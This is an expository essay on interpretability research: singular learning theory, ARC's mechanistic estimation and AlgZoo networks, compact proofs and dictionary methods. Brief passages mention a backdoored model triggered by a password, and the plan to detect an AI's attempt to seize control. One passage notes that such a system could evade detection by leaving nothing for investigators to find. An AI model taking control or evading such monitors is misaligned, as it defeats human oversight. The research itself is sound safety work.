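Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a way to detect changes in a network without knowing in advance what it is learning. It measures how freely the weights can vary without making the network noticeably worse. Consider all the settings of the weights near a trained solution whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. Apart from a possible logarithmic factor, the volume of this region shrinks as

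$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

when $\varepsilon$ gets small. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. If a network has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and its loss is $a^2+b^2$, the region is a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. If the loss is just $a^2$, then $b$ can vary freely. The region is a strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and $\lambda$ is ½. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution, because someone could write down the weights with less precision.

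The theory predicts a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. With $n$ training examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda\ln n,$$

where $L$ is its average loss. A solution with a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 10 beats one with a loss of 0.09 and a coefficient of 50 until there are about 43,000 examples. The preference then switches, and behaviour can change abruptly. Language models learn by gradient descent, however, and it isn't clear how closely this resembles Bayesian learning.

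Researchers estimate the coefficient by randomly disturbing the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Hoogland and colleagues tracked it in a two-layer language model and used it to divide training into stages. The model learned common word pairs, then longer phrases, and then formed the two kinds of attention head needed for induction. In a paper presented in 2025, Wang and colleagues measured the coefficient for individual attention heads and could distinguish several types of head by how their coefficients changed during training.

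Work on larger models has concentrated on compression. Urdshals and colleagues report in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) that the coefficient closely tracks how far the Pythia models' weights can be compressed before performance suffers. Such measurements can show that a model has changed and roughly how complex it has become, but researchers still have to look at its circuits or behaviour to find out what it has learned.

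### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that results about training are beginning to form a unified theory, which they call learning mechanics. They think the obstacle is complexity rather than missing information, because researchers know the exact rule by which a network's weights change and can record every weight at every step.

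They cite five kinds of progress: simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, limiting cases such as infinitely wide networks, simple empirical laws, a better understanding of training settings, and patterns that recur across very different networks. An example of the first kind shows how a smooth training rule can produce sudden learning. Suppose that a network multiplies its input by two weights in succession and should learn to return the input unchanged. If both weights equal $w$, their product $u = w^2$ should become 1. Training on the squared error in very small steps gives

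$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(1-u).$$

When $u$ is close to zero, so is its rate of growth. A network with a single weight has no such delay:

| Training time | Single weight | Product of two weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Each of the two weights is nearly useless until the other has grown. A similar dependence may delay induction heads, which can't work until another head records the previous token, although the equation describes a much simpler system.

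Simon and colleagues want a theory that starts from the training rule, makes quantitative predictions and states clearly where it breaks down. They compare this theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two to support each other. They intend the theory mainly to predict averages and other summary statistics, not to describe everything in a network. It might predict the loss of the next large model, or how often training produces a certain ability. To find out whether a particular trained model has that ability, a company will have to test the model or examine its internals.

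## Explanations that an algorithm can use and no person needs to read

Testing is a slow way to measure rare behaviour. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in 10¹⁸, testers who try random inputs will need about 10¹⁸ runs to see it happen once. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which knowledge of the model's structure makes the job far shorter. An output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one output in a million, and the conditions are independent. We can therefore multiply:

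$$10^{-6}\times 10^{-6}\times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

A rough estimate of each probability takes about a million runs, so three million runs do the work of 10¹⁸.

The saving depends on the conditions being independent. Suppose that in one of every thousand cases where the first condition holds, the other two hold as well. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal this dependence. Showing that the conditions are independent therefore requires analysing how the model works.

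The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use structure of this kind in real models, though it expects most of that structure to be far too complicated for people to follow. It imagines an explanation written in a formal language, perhaps as long as the network and just as unreadable, which an algorithm would use to estimate how the network behaves. Most interpretability researchers want an explanation that is both true and short enough for a person to use, but ARC requires only that it be true. The full trace still doesn't count as an explanation, because it covers only one input.

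### Deducing an average from the weights

A mechanistic estimate of a network's average behaviour is one that an algorithm deduces from the network's weights and structure. Sampling relies on induction, since it assumes that the inputs tried are typical of the rest. ARC gives the example of a network that has returned 1 on all of the hundred inputs tried so far. Sampling would estimate the average output as 1. A mechanistic method whose only explanation is a crude argument for an average of 0 should count those hundred inputs as 1 and every other input as 0, because nothing in the explanation connects the tried inputs to the rest. If the network does return 1 on every input, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, but the method can't estimate 1 without it.

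The simplest mechanistic methods pass averages through a network one step at a time. Take a circuit with three switches, each on half the time, that outputs 1 if switches 1 and 2 are both on and switches 2 and 3 are both on. Each pair is on a quarter of the time, and multiplying gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because the circuit needs only three switches to be on. Multiplying ignores the fact that both pairs contain switch 2. If $A$ and $B$ are the two pairs, their covariance, which measures how they vary together, makes up the difference:

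$$\mathbb{E}[AB] = \mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[B] + \mathrm{Cov}(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{16} = \tfrac{1}{8}.$$

Covariance propagation extends this idea to a whole network. It describes each layer's activations by a normal distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), which is completely specified by its averages, variances and covariances. It uses one layer's distribution to calculate these statistics for the next layer, then treats that layer's activations as normally distributed too, although they usually aren't quite.

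For example, suppose that a tiny network takes a normally distributed input $x$ with average 0 and variance 1. It computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, adds them, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU again. The estimate of its average output depends on what we keep track of:

| Statistics tracked | Estimated average output |
| --- | --- |
| Averages | 0 |
| Averages and variances | 0.238 |
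| Averages, variances and covariances | 0.153 |
| Correct answer | 0.167 |

The second estimate is too high because the first two neurons are never active together, so their sum varies less than the sum of two independent neurons would. Including covariances corrects this. The remaining error arises because the sum equals the absolute value of $x$, which is never negative and so doesn't follow a bell curve. More elaborate methods also track departures from a bell curve, but they need more computation.

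### The matching sampling principle

ARC judges a mechanistic estimate by comparing it with sampling that uses the same amount of compute. If we run a network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs and average the outputs, the expected squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. If the output is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, its variance is 0.25, so 10,000 runs give a typical error of half a percentage point.

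The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least this well. It holds that for every architecture $M$ there is an estimator $G$, and for any weights $\theta$ there is an explanation $\pi$ whose length is at most proportional to the number of weights. Given this explanation, $G$ takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed for $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, and

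$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

The input has two parts, $c$ and $x$. Given $c$, $G$ has to estimate the network's average output over all values of $x$.

ARC added $c$ because without it there would be only one average to estimate, and an explanation could satisfy the principle trivially by containing the answer. If $c$ is a random string of 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, too many for an explanation of the permitted length to list all the answers. The explanation must instead contain information that the estimator can use to work them out. ARC requires accuracy only on average over $c$, because some values of $c$ may pose problems that no explanation of the network would help to solve.

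ARC aims only to match sampling because some of a network's behaviour can be accidental, and an estimator may have to run the network to find that part out. Suppose a network has a 100-bit input, but only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of the 1,024 possible patterns of those bits happen to give the output 1. The explanation should state that the other 90 bits don't matter. It need not include the 49%, which is an accident, because the estimator can run the network once on each pattern and get the exact answer. The same number of random samples would typically be off by 1.6 percentage points, too much to tell 49% from 50%. But if there is only time for 512 runs, the estimator has to assume that the remaining patterns split evenly, and its error is only somewhat smaller than that of sampling. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

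### Counting bits of surprise

An estimate can beat sampling even when the explanation behind it is incomplete. ARC judges whether an explanation is complete using surprise accounting, which adds how surprising the explanation's own facts are to how surprising the network's performance remains given the explanation. A check with a one in two chance of succeeding adds one bit, and a check with a one in 2,048 chance adds 11 bits, because 2¹¹ is 2,048.

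ARC considers a network fully understood if the total surprise is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights. Training picks out unusual weights, so some surprise is unavoidable. A higher total suggests that something the explanation leaves as coincidence has a reason.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026), a collection of very small trained networks, includes one simple enough for us to follow the whole count. Its task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, and since its sequences contain only two numbers, it has to find the smaller one. It reads the numbers one at a time into two neurons:

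$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t).$$

The network has ten weights: two in $W^{hi}$, four in $W^{hh}$, and four that turn the final activations into a score for each position.

ARC also hand-built a version that is always right. Once it has read $x_0$ and $x_1$, its neurons have activations $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$. For 3 followed by 1, the activations are 0 and 2, and the network correctly picks the second number.

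The trained network only approximates this and gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. It picks the second number when $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$ is positive, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive coefficients whose values differ across six regions of the input plane. In four regions, the answer is right as long as a particular one of the coefficients is larger. In the other two, where the decision switches from one number to the other, the coefficients need to be almost equal.

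| What ARC checked | Bits of surprise |
| --- | --- |
| The signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four in $W^{hh}$ is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to one part in 2,048 in each of two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The explanation predicts an error rate of one in 2π × 2,048, or about one in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate, so almost no surprise remains. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to measure a rate this small, whereas these checks take a few operations. ARC thinks it plausible that training supplied about 40 bits of optimisation, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. ARC therefore regards the network as fully understood. This part of the argument is weaker than the count, because ARC did not measure the bits of optimisation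 separately.

### From 10 weights to 432

ARC released AlgZoo during a debate between ambitious interpretability researchers and those who, like Nanda's team at DeepMind, judge interpretability by how much it helps with practical tasks. ARC argues that the ambitious researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks.

Checking every region stops working as networks grow. The number of regions rises exponentially with depth, so the surprise soon exceeds the number of bits needed to store the weights, which is an upper limit on how much optimisation could have gone into choosing them. The next network that ARC describes has 32 weights and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. It thinks it more or less understands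 the network. It also built an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

The third network has 16 neurons and 432 weights, and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Here, the researchers looked for neurons with recognisable functions, as circuit researchers do. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the others and together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes on the sum of the two neurons' previous activations, and neuron 4 takes on the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. For example:

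| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Three more neurons compute related quantities. Two of these involve the largest number when one recent number is left out. Leaving a number out lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, so these quantities help locate the largest number. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

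Many circuit researchers would count this as a good start, but it doesn't yet explain the network's 95.3% accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them with neurons in the handmade network. Its descriptions of the first five are also approximate, and the errors grow as the neurons become more complicated. ARC could not use the analysis to estimate the network's accuracy competitively with sampling, and has made this a public challenge. Because an estimate for a single network could be right by luck, ARC recommends testing each method on many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights.

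Martin Keane, one of several people who responded in online comments, found that the network's activations follow a spiral over time and that the set of active neurons is fairly stable after a large input. Once that set is known, ordinary linear methods can describe much of the computation. Another commenter asked for an accuracy estimate deduced from the weights rather than from correlations observed in runs, and Keane reported getting close.

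Later in the year, Christiano (2026) announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was returning to lead the organisation. In the comments, he wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be "a huge milestone". A commenter claimed in reply to have solved the 432-weight network by calculating its accuracy from the weights. The reported result, 0.953019, was exactly the figure obtained by sampling. The code is private, an AI model wrote the summary of the results, and nobody from ARC confirmed the claim in the discussion. The exact match is also suspicious, because sampling would need at least tens of billions of independent random inputs to be accurate to six decimal places. Both figures may instead come from counting the network's mistakes on the same set of inputs.

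### Estimates for wide random networks

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons with random weights, $n$ neurons in every layer and normally distributed inputs in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method estimates the average output of a particular network from its weights, without running the network.

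The method, cumulant propagation, extends covariance propagation. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of order three and above are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations depart from normality. The algorithm carries every cumulant up to a chosen order $K$ from layer to layer. It uses simple algebra to compute the effect of multiplying by the weights, and polynomial approximations for activation functions such as ReLU.

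A problem arises when the same neuron appears more than once in a cumulant. The formula for the covariance of two neurons after the activation function contains their earlier covariance raised to the powers 1, 2, 3 and so on. In a layer of 256 neurons, the covariance of two different neurons is typically around 1/√256, or 0.06. Its cube is about 0.0002, so we can ignore the later terms. But a neuron's covariance with itself is around 1, and so is its cube, so ignoring the later terms causes an error that remains however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate these cases separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell as the networks grew wider.

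They proved that, at a fixed depth, their best algorithm needs time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$, whereas sampling needs $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and applies when the required error is small enough. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked cumulants up to order four.

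These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the current code often takes more wall-clock time than sampling, because the researchers did not seriously try to optimise it for hardware.

The results for rare events are closer to ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that it outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. Using about as much compute as 5,695 samples would take, their method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. About 99% of the time, that many samples would contain no such event, and the sampling estimate would be zero.

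Developers could in principle train networks on such estimates. A rare disaster may never occur during ordinary training, which then does nothing to prevent it, but a mechanistic estimate could include its probability. As a first demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using only a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

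Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because their activations are close to normal, so a few low-order cumulants capture most of what matters. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important. An extreme case is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a certain password, since this rare behaviour wouldn't follow from a normal distribution. ARC hopes to handle such cases with "advice", an explanation that identifies which extra statistics to track. An algorithm would update the advice at every training step. ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and updating the advice to the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder.

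The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made some progress on a network with two layers of weights, only the second of which is trained, but in 2025 it had not fully solved even this case. Real inputs are also harder to handle, because the experiments used inputs with an exact mathematical description and no comparable formula exists for the text that a language model receives. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher lists a description of the relevant inputs among the things the complete method would need.

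Work also continues on the base case of random networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of these networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, notes that existing methods break down as networks get deeper and calls the problem of trained networks "remarkably hard".

### Whether anyone can find the explanations

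According to the matching sampling principle, a suitable explanation exists, but it is useful only if someone can find it. Christiano divides ARC's plan into two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. People have nearly always eventually explained regularities like simulated billiard balls repeatedly gathering on one side of the table, or a search algorithm working far more often than expected. He thinks this bet is very likely to succeed, and notes that the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a similar belief the "no coincidence principle".

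The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and explained many phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviour in networks, so Christiano hopes that it can also find the explanations. A version of the matching sampling principle makes this precise by requiring an explaining algorithm that observes training and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. ARC would consider doubling the cost of a model a small expense if it avoided a catastrophe.

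Christiano gives the second bet less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. The AlgZoo results are mild evidence against the bet, because gradient descent found the 432-weight network and researchers who worked hard on it still couldn't explain its accuracy. But the researchers mostly worked by hand, and the bet is about an automated search that doesn't yet exist for trained networks. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a good chance this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

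### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its principle depends on the word. Plain sampling already meets the requirements on time and expected error, so without the word the principle would be trivially true. ARC's rule of thumb, which it admits isn't entirely correct, is that a mechanistic method avoids random sampling. Mechanistic methods are hard to distinguish from sampling because they may also run the network, as in the example with 1,024 patterns. Unlike with random sampling, though, there is a reason to think those patterns cover everything that matters.

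ARC replies that its researchers agree well enough on what counts as mechanistic to guide their work. A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle might itself provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but it can't do so while it relies on the undefined term "mechanistic". The vagueness matters less for particular results. Without defining the term, we can see that Wu and colleagues' algorithm never runs the network and compare its errors with those of sampling.

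### Relying on something nobody can read

In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, a commenter asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like. Christiano answered that it should make it possible to predict how often the program beats another program from a given position, with less computation than playing the games, though it wouldn't teach anybody the rules of chess. It should also help find positions that violate the assumptions on which the program's success depends.

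If the program stopped trying to win in certain situations, the estimated probability of winning would fall, but the explanation would not include a statement that the program had stopped trying. Christiano wants to use the same approach to detect attempts by an AI system to seize control. People would ask for an estimate of the probability that an investigation of an incident would find something badly wrong, and that estimate should jump when the system begins such an attempt.

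ARC doesn't require the estimator to check that the explanation is accurate, even though people can't read it to check for themselves. In the version where an algorithm builds the explanation during training, the principle already guarantees accuracy on average over the randomness of training. That is weaker than a guarantee for one particular model, and much weaker than a compact proof, which establishes a definite bound on a network's performance. ARC thinks a version with verification is possible, but it would multiply the estimator's permitted running time by the number of weights. ARC expects this to be impractical, which seems a safe assumption for a model with 70 billion weights.

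People can also use an estimator only for questions they can state precisely. One commenter objected that whether an action serves somebody's intentions depends on the person and the context, so no analysis of a network's computation can settle it. Another asked what would preserve the intended meaning of even a well-specified property once ARC builds explanations and training objectives around it. Christiano replied to the second commenter that ARC is starting with precisely defined computations and will later need a way to refer to the hidden causes of what people observe. He has some ideas for this, but calls them "far from a complete story". Such a method matters for the question about investigations, because a system that took control without leaving anything for investigators to find would not raise the estimate.

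## How much accuracy is lost when an explanation is shortened

ARC is willing to use explanations that nobody can read. Researchers who want an explanation that people can understand have to make it much shorter than the full trace, which usually makes it less accurate. How much accuracy is lost depends partly on what "short" means. Researchers count an explanation's parts, measure its description length in bits or the computing time needed to use or check it, or test whether a person can predict the output from it.

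These measures can disagree even for a tiny network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Here are three descriptions of one of them:

| Description | Parts | Length | Work per prediction | Can a person predict the output? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
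| A table of every input and its output | 16.8 million rows | 100 million bits | One look-up | Yes |
| The weights | 8,320 numbers | About 270,000 bits | A full run of the network | No |
| "It attends most to the largest number and copies it" | 2 steps | One sentence | A few comparisons | Yes, except for its mistakes |

The weights are a much shorter description than the table, but a person can't read the answer from them as they can from the table. The sentence is the shortest of the three, but it leaves out which inputs the network gets wrong.

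Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, warn that explanations may rank differently under different kinds of simplicity. They find counting parts especially problematic, because it is often unclear what counts as one part, and a very complicated part counts the same as a simple one. Description length is also an imperfect measure. In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they note that compressing a file into a zip archive makes it shorter but not obviously easier to understand.

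### What else makes an explanation good

Simplicity can't be the only criterion, since "the network always outputs 0" is simpler than any true explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore collect other "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. An explanation should fit both the data it was made to explain (accuracy) and new data (fruitfulness), and it should rule out many possible outcomes (precision).

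It should also connect observations that would otherwise look like coincidences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this co-explanation and define it as

$$\log\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i\mid E)},$$

where $E$ is the explanation and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the observations. Suppose that two attention heads are each active half the time, and always together. An explanation on which one signal drives both gives a probability of ½ to seeing both active, whereas treating them separately gives ¼. The first explanation earns one bit of co-explanation.

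A good explanation is also hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. To express this as a score, Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the logarithm of an explanation's accuracy and subtract its complexity. No small change to a good explanation should improve its score. If an added exception takes 20 bits to state but improves the fit by only 5 bits, the explanation is better without it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared clustering, sparse autoencoders, causal circuit analysis and compact proofs. They found that current methods often neglect simplicity and the connections between observations, and that compact proofs take many explanatory virtues into account. Jaburi contributed the text of one proof to Gross and colleagues' paper, so this assessment of compact proofs isn't entirely independent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour explanations with more virtues "all else equal", which doesn't settle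 how much accuracy to give up for a shorter explanation, though compact proofs make it possible to measure that tradeoff.

### Proving how accurate a network is

A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy. It consists of a program that calculates a number from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument that the network's accuracy is at least this number. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of operations needed to run the program. A short, true explanation should allow a short proof with a high guaranteed minimum.

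The transformers have one layer with one attention head and no MLP. The 151 trained from different random starts had an average accuracy of 99.92%. Each number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower number, so 40 receives about 41 times as much as 37. The head then copies what it attends to.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The brute-force proof uses none of it and runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations and gives the exact accuracy.

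The cubic proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network gets the answer right when all the smaller numbers shift the output in the same direction, it will also be right when they shift it in different directions. To certify the input 50, 12, 31, 20, the proof only needs to check simpler inputs made from the same numbers, each containing only the largest number (50), the last number (20) and at most one other. This takes about four million times less computation than brute force. But the proof counts an input as wrong if the network fails on any of its simpler versions, even if the network gets the input itself right.

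The sub-cubic proofs group all the numbers that are far enough below the largest and assume the worst case for each group, instead of checking every possible third number.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
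| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the free parameters someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour after accepting the explanation. By this measure, the proof with simplified attention is simpler than the ordinary sub-cubic proof, but it takes more operations.

The averaging trick shows how understanding a network can recover accuracy without making the proof much longer. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of a sum of two terms. For one input the terms are 10 and 0, and for another they are 0 and 10. The sum is always 10, but minimising each term separately gives 0 + 0 = 0. If we know that the second term depends almost entirely on something it shares with the first, we can add its average to the first term before minimising, which gives the right answer. In the sub-cubic proof, the trick raises the guaranteed accuracy from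 0.349 to 0.702.

The guarantee also depends on how closely the explanation matches the network. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number. Among the 151 networks, those that fit this assumption better tended to get higher guarantees from proofs of the same length.

### Why small errors ruin a proof

The sub-cubic proof guarantees only 70% accuracy because it can't rule out errors on the other 30% of inputs, though the network gets nearly all of those right. The gap therefore doesn't mean that the explanation fails on those inputs. Gross and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to "compounding structureless errors".

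The attention head multiplies several matrices of weights. Each matrix is the sum of a very simple matrix and a small remainder that looks like noise. Nobody knows how the remainders combine, so a proof has to assume the worst case. If 1,000 remainders are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum will typically be about 32 in size, but a proof must allow for a sum of 1,000. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed essentially nothing.

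Depth makes this worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives the limit on the error after layer $l$ as

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can stretch a difference in its input, and $\delta_l$ is the new error that the explanation introduces there. If every layer could double a difference and adds 0.01, the limit after ten layers is about 10, even if the real error has hardly grown.

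Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, researchers can't shorten the proof by studying the network more closely. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. ARC, which funded their work, takes this approach.

### Proofs for other networks

Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition described what enters and leaves the network's MLP, but not how the MLP turns one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for a related transformer that adds two numbers, $a$ and $b$, modulo 59. They found that each neuron in effect calculates the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, so that together the neurons approximate an integral:

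$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

The right-hand side is the same wave that the clock algorithm uses to score each possible answer $c$ at frequency $k$.

Yip and colleagues used a known bound on the difference between an integral and a sum of rectangles to limit the MLP's error. This took time proportional to the MLP's number of weights, without trying every pair of numbers. This part of the error has a known structure, so the proof doesn't have to treat it as noise. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* cites a similar result by Wu and others for networks trained on group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. In that work, a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee for the same length of proof.

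People had to write all these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* shows how to derive a proof from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs many layers from a single set of features. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the method guarantees nothing about the whole model but gives a meaningful limit for a single MLP layer.

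Shortened explanations lose accuracy partly because several features affect the same neuron, and describing the features one at a time leaves out their interactions. Researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on these interactions, then kept only the strongest feature at each neuron. A middle layer retained 63% of the performance that all the features together had recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. A stronger penalty made the strongest features even more dominant but halved the performance of the full reconstruction.

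Larger models have so far required bigger compromises. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a circuit for closing quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2. Software could check the circuit on all 1,280 prompts in a declared set, but the researchers had first removed the model's normalisation steps and replaced some attention heads with programs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) says that proof and verification methods still work only on small models.

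### How long is a dictionary of features?

Description length gives a fuller account of a sparse autoencoder than the number of active features, because it also counts the bits needed to say which ones are active. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe a sparse autoencoder's explanation of a single run as a list of active features and their strengths. Suppose that every feature is equally likely to be active and that each strength takes 8 bits:

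| Size of dictionary | Bits to name a feature | Active features | Bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 | 12 | 20 | 20 × (12 + 8) = 400 |
| 16.8 million | 24 | 15 | 15 × (24 + 8) = 480 |

The larger dictionary uses fewer parts but needs more bits. The total should also include the bits needed to describe the dictionary and to correct its errors. If the bits describing the dictionary were left out, the best dictionary would have one feature for every text in the training data. Each text would activate only one feature and be reconstructed perfectly, but the dictionary would be as long as the data.

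Even large dictionaries lose a lot of accuracy. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4. The model then performed only as well as GPT-4 would have with about 10% of its training compute. A dictionary also may not always reduce the number of parts in an explanation. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders.

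A shorter description can also reproduce the output while being wrong about the mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same results, so measuring error in the output wouldn't detect the change. The same kind of shortcut moved all the Copenhagen features to the first layer in Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graph.

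### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition avoids replacing the network with a different one. It splits the original weights into simple parts and looks for the few parts that matter for each input. In Bushnaq and colleagues' version, every weight matrix $W$ is approximately a sum

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}.$$

Each part measures how strongly the activations point in the direction $V_c$ and outputs a corresponding amount in the direction $U_c$. A second network learns to predict which parts are needed for each token.

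Checking that the model still works after removing all the unneeded parts at once is too weak a test. Two parts might have large, opposite effects, so that removing both changes nothing but removing either one ruins the output. The method could also create a separate part for every training example, which would only be a look-up table. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore train the parts so that removing any combination of unneeded ones preserves the output, including combinations that an adversarial search chooses to do the most damage.

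In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method found about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. Each part consists of between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so the description for one token still contains several hundred thousand numbers, compared with about 28 million in the weights it replaces.

| What the researchers kept | Loss | Share of training compute needed for the same loss |
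| --- | --- | --- |
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed parts | 2.94 | 12% |

Keeping only the needed parts raises the loss by 0.23, so the model gives the correct token about a fifth less probability on average. The same drop in accuracy looks very large when measured in training compute, because the last small improvements in a model take most of its training.

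The short description did worse in the adversarial test, which searched for a damaging combination of "unneeded" parts. After 20 steps, the outputs differed from the original model's by 0.83 on a scale where 0 means identical predictions, and after 320 steps they differed by 40. The parts left out of the description can therefore matter a lot in the worst case, as small remainders do in a compact proof. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can always exploit a little random noise in inactive circuits. They would accept a description that is right in nearly every case people care about.

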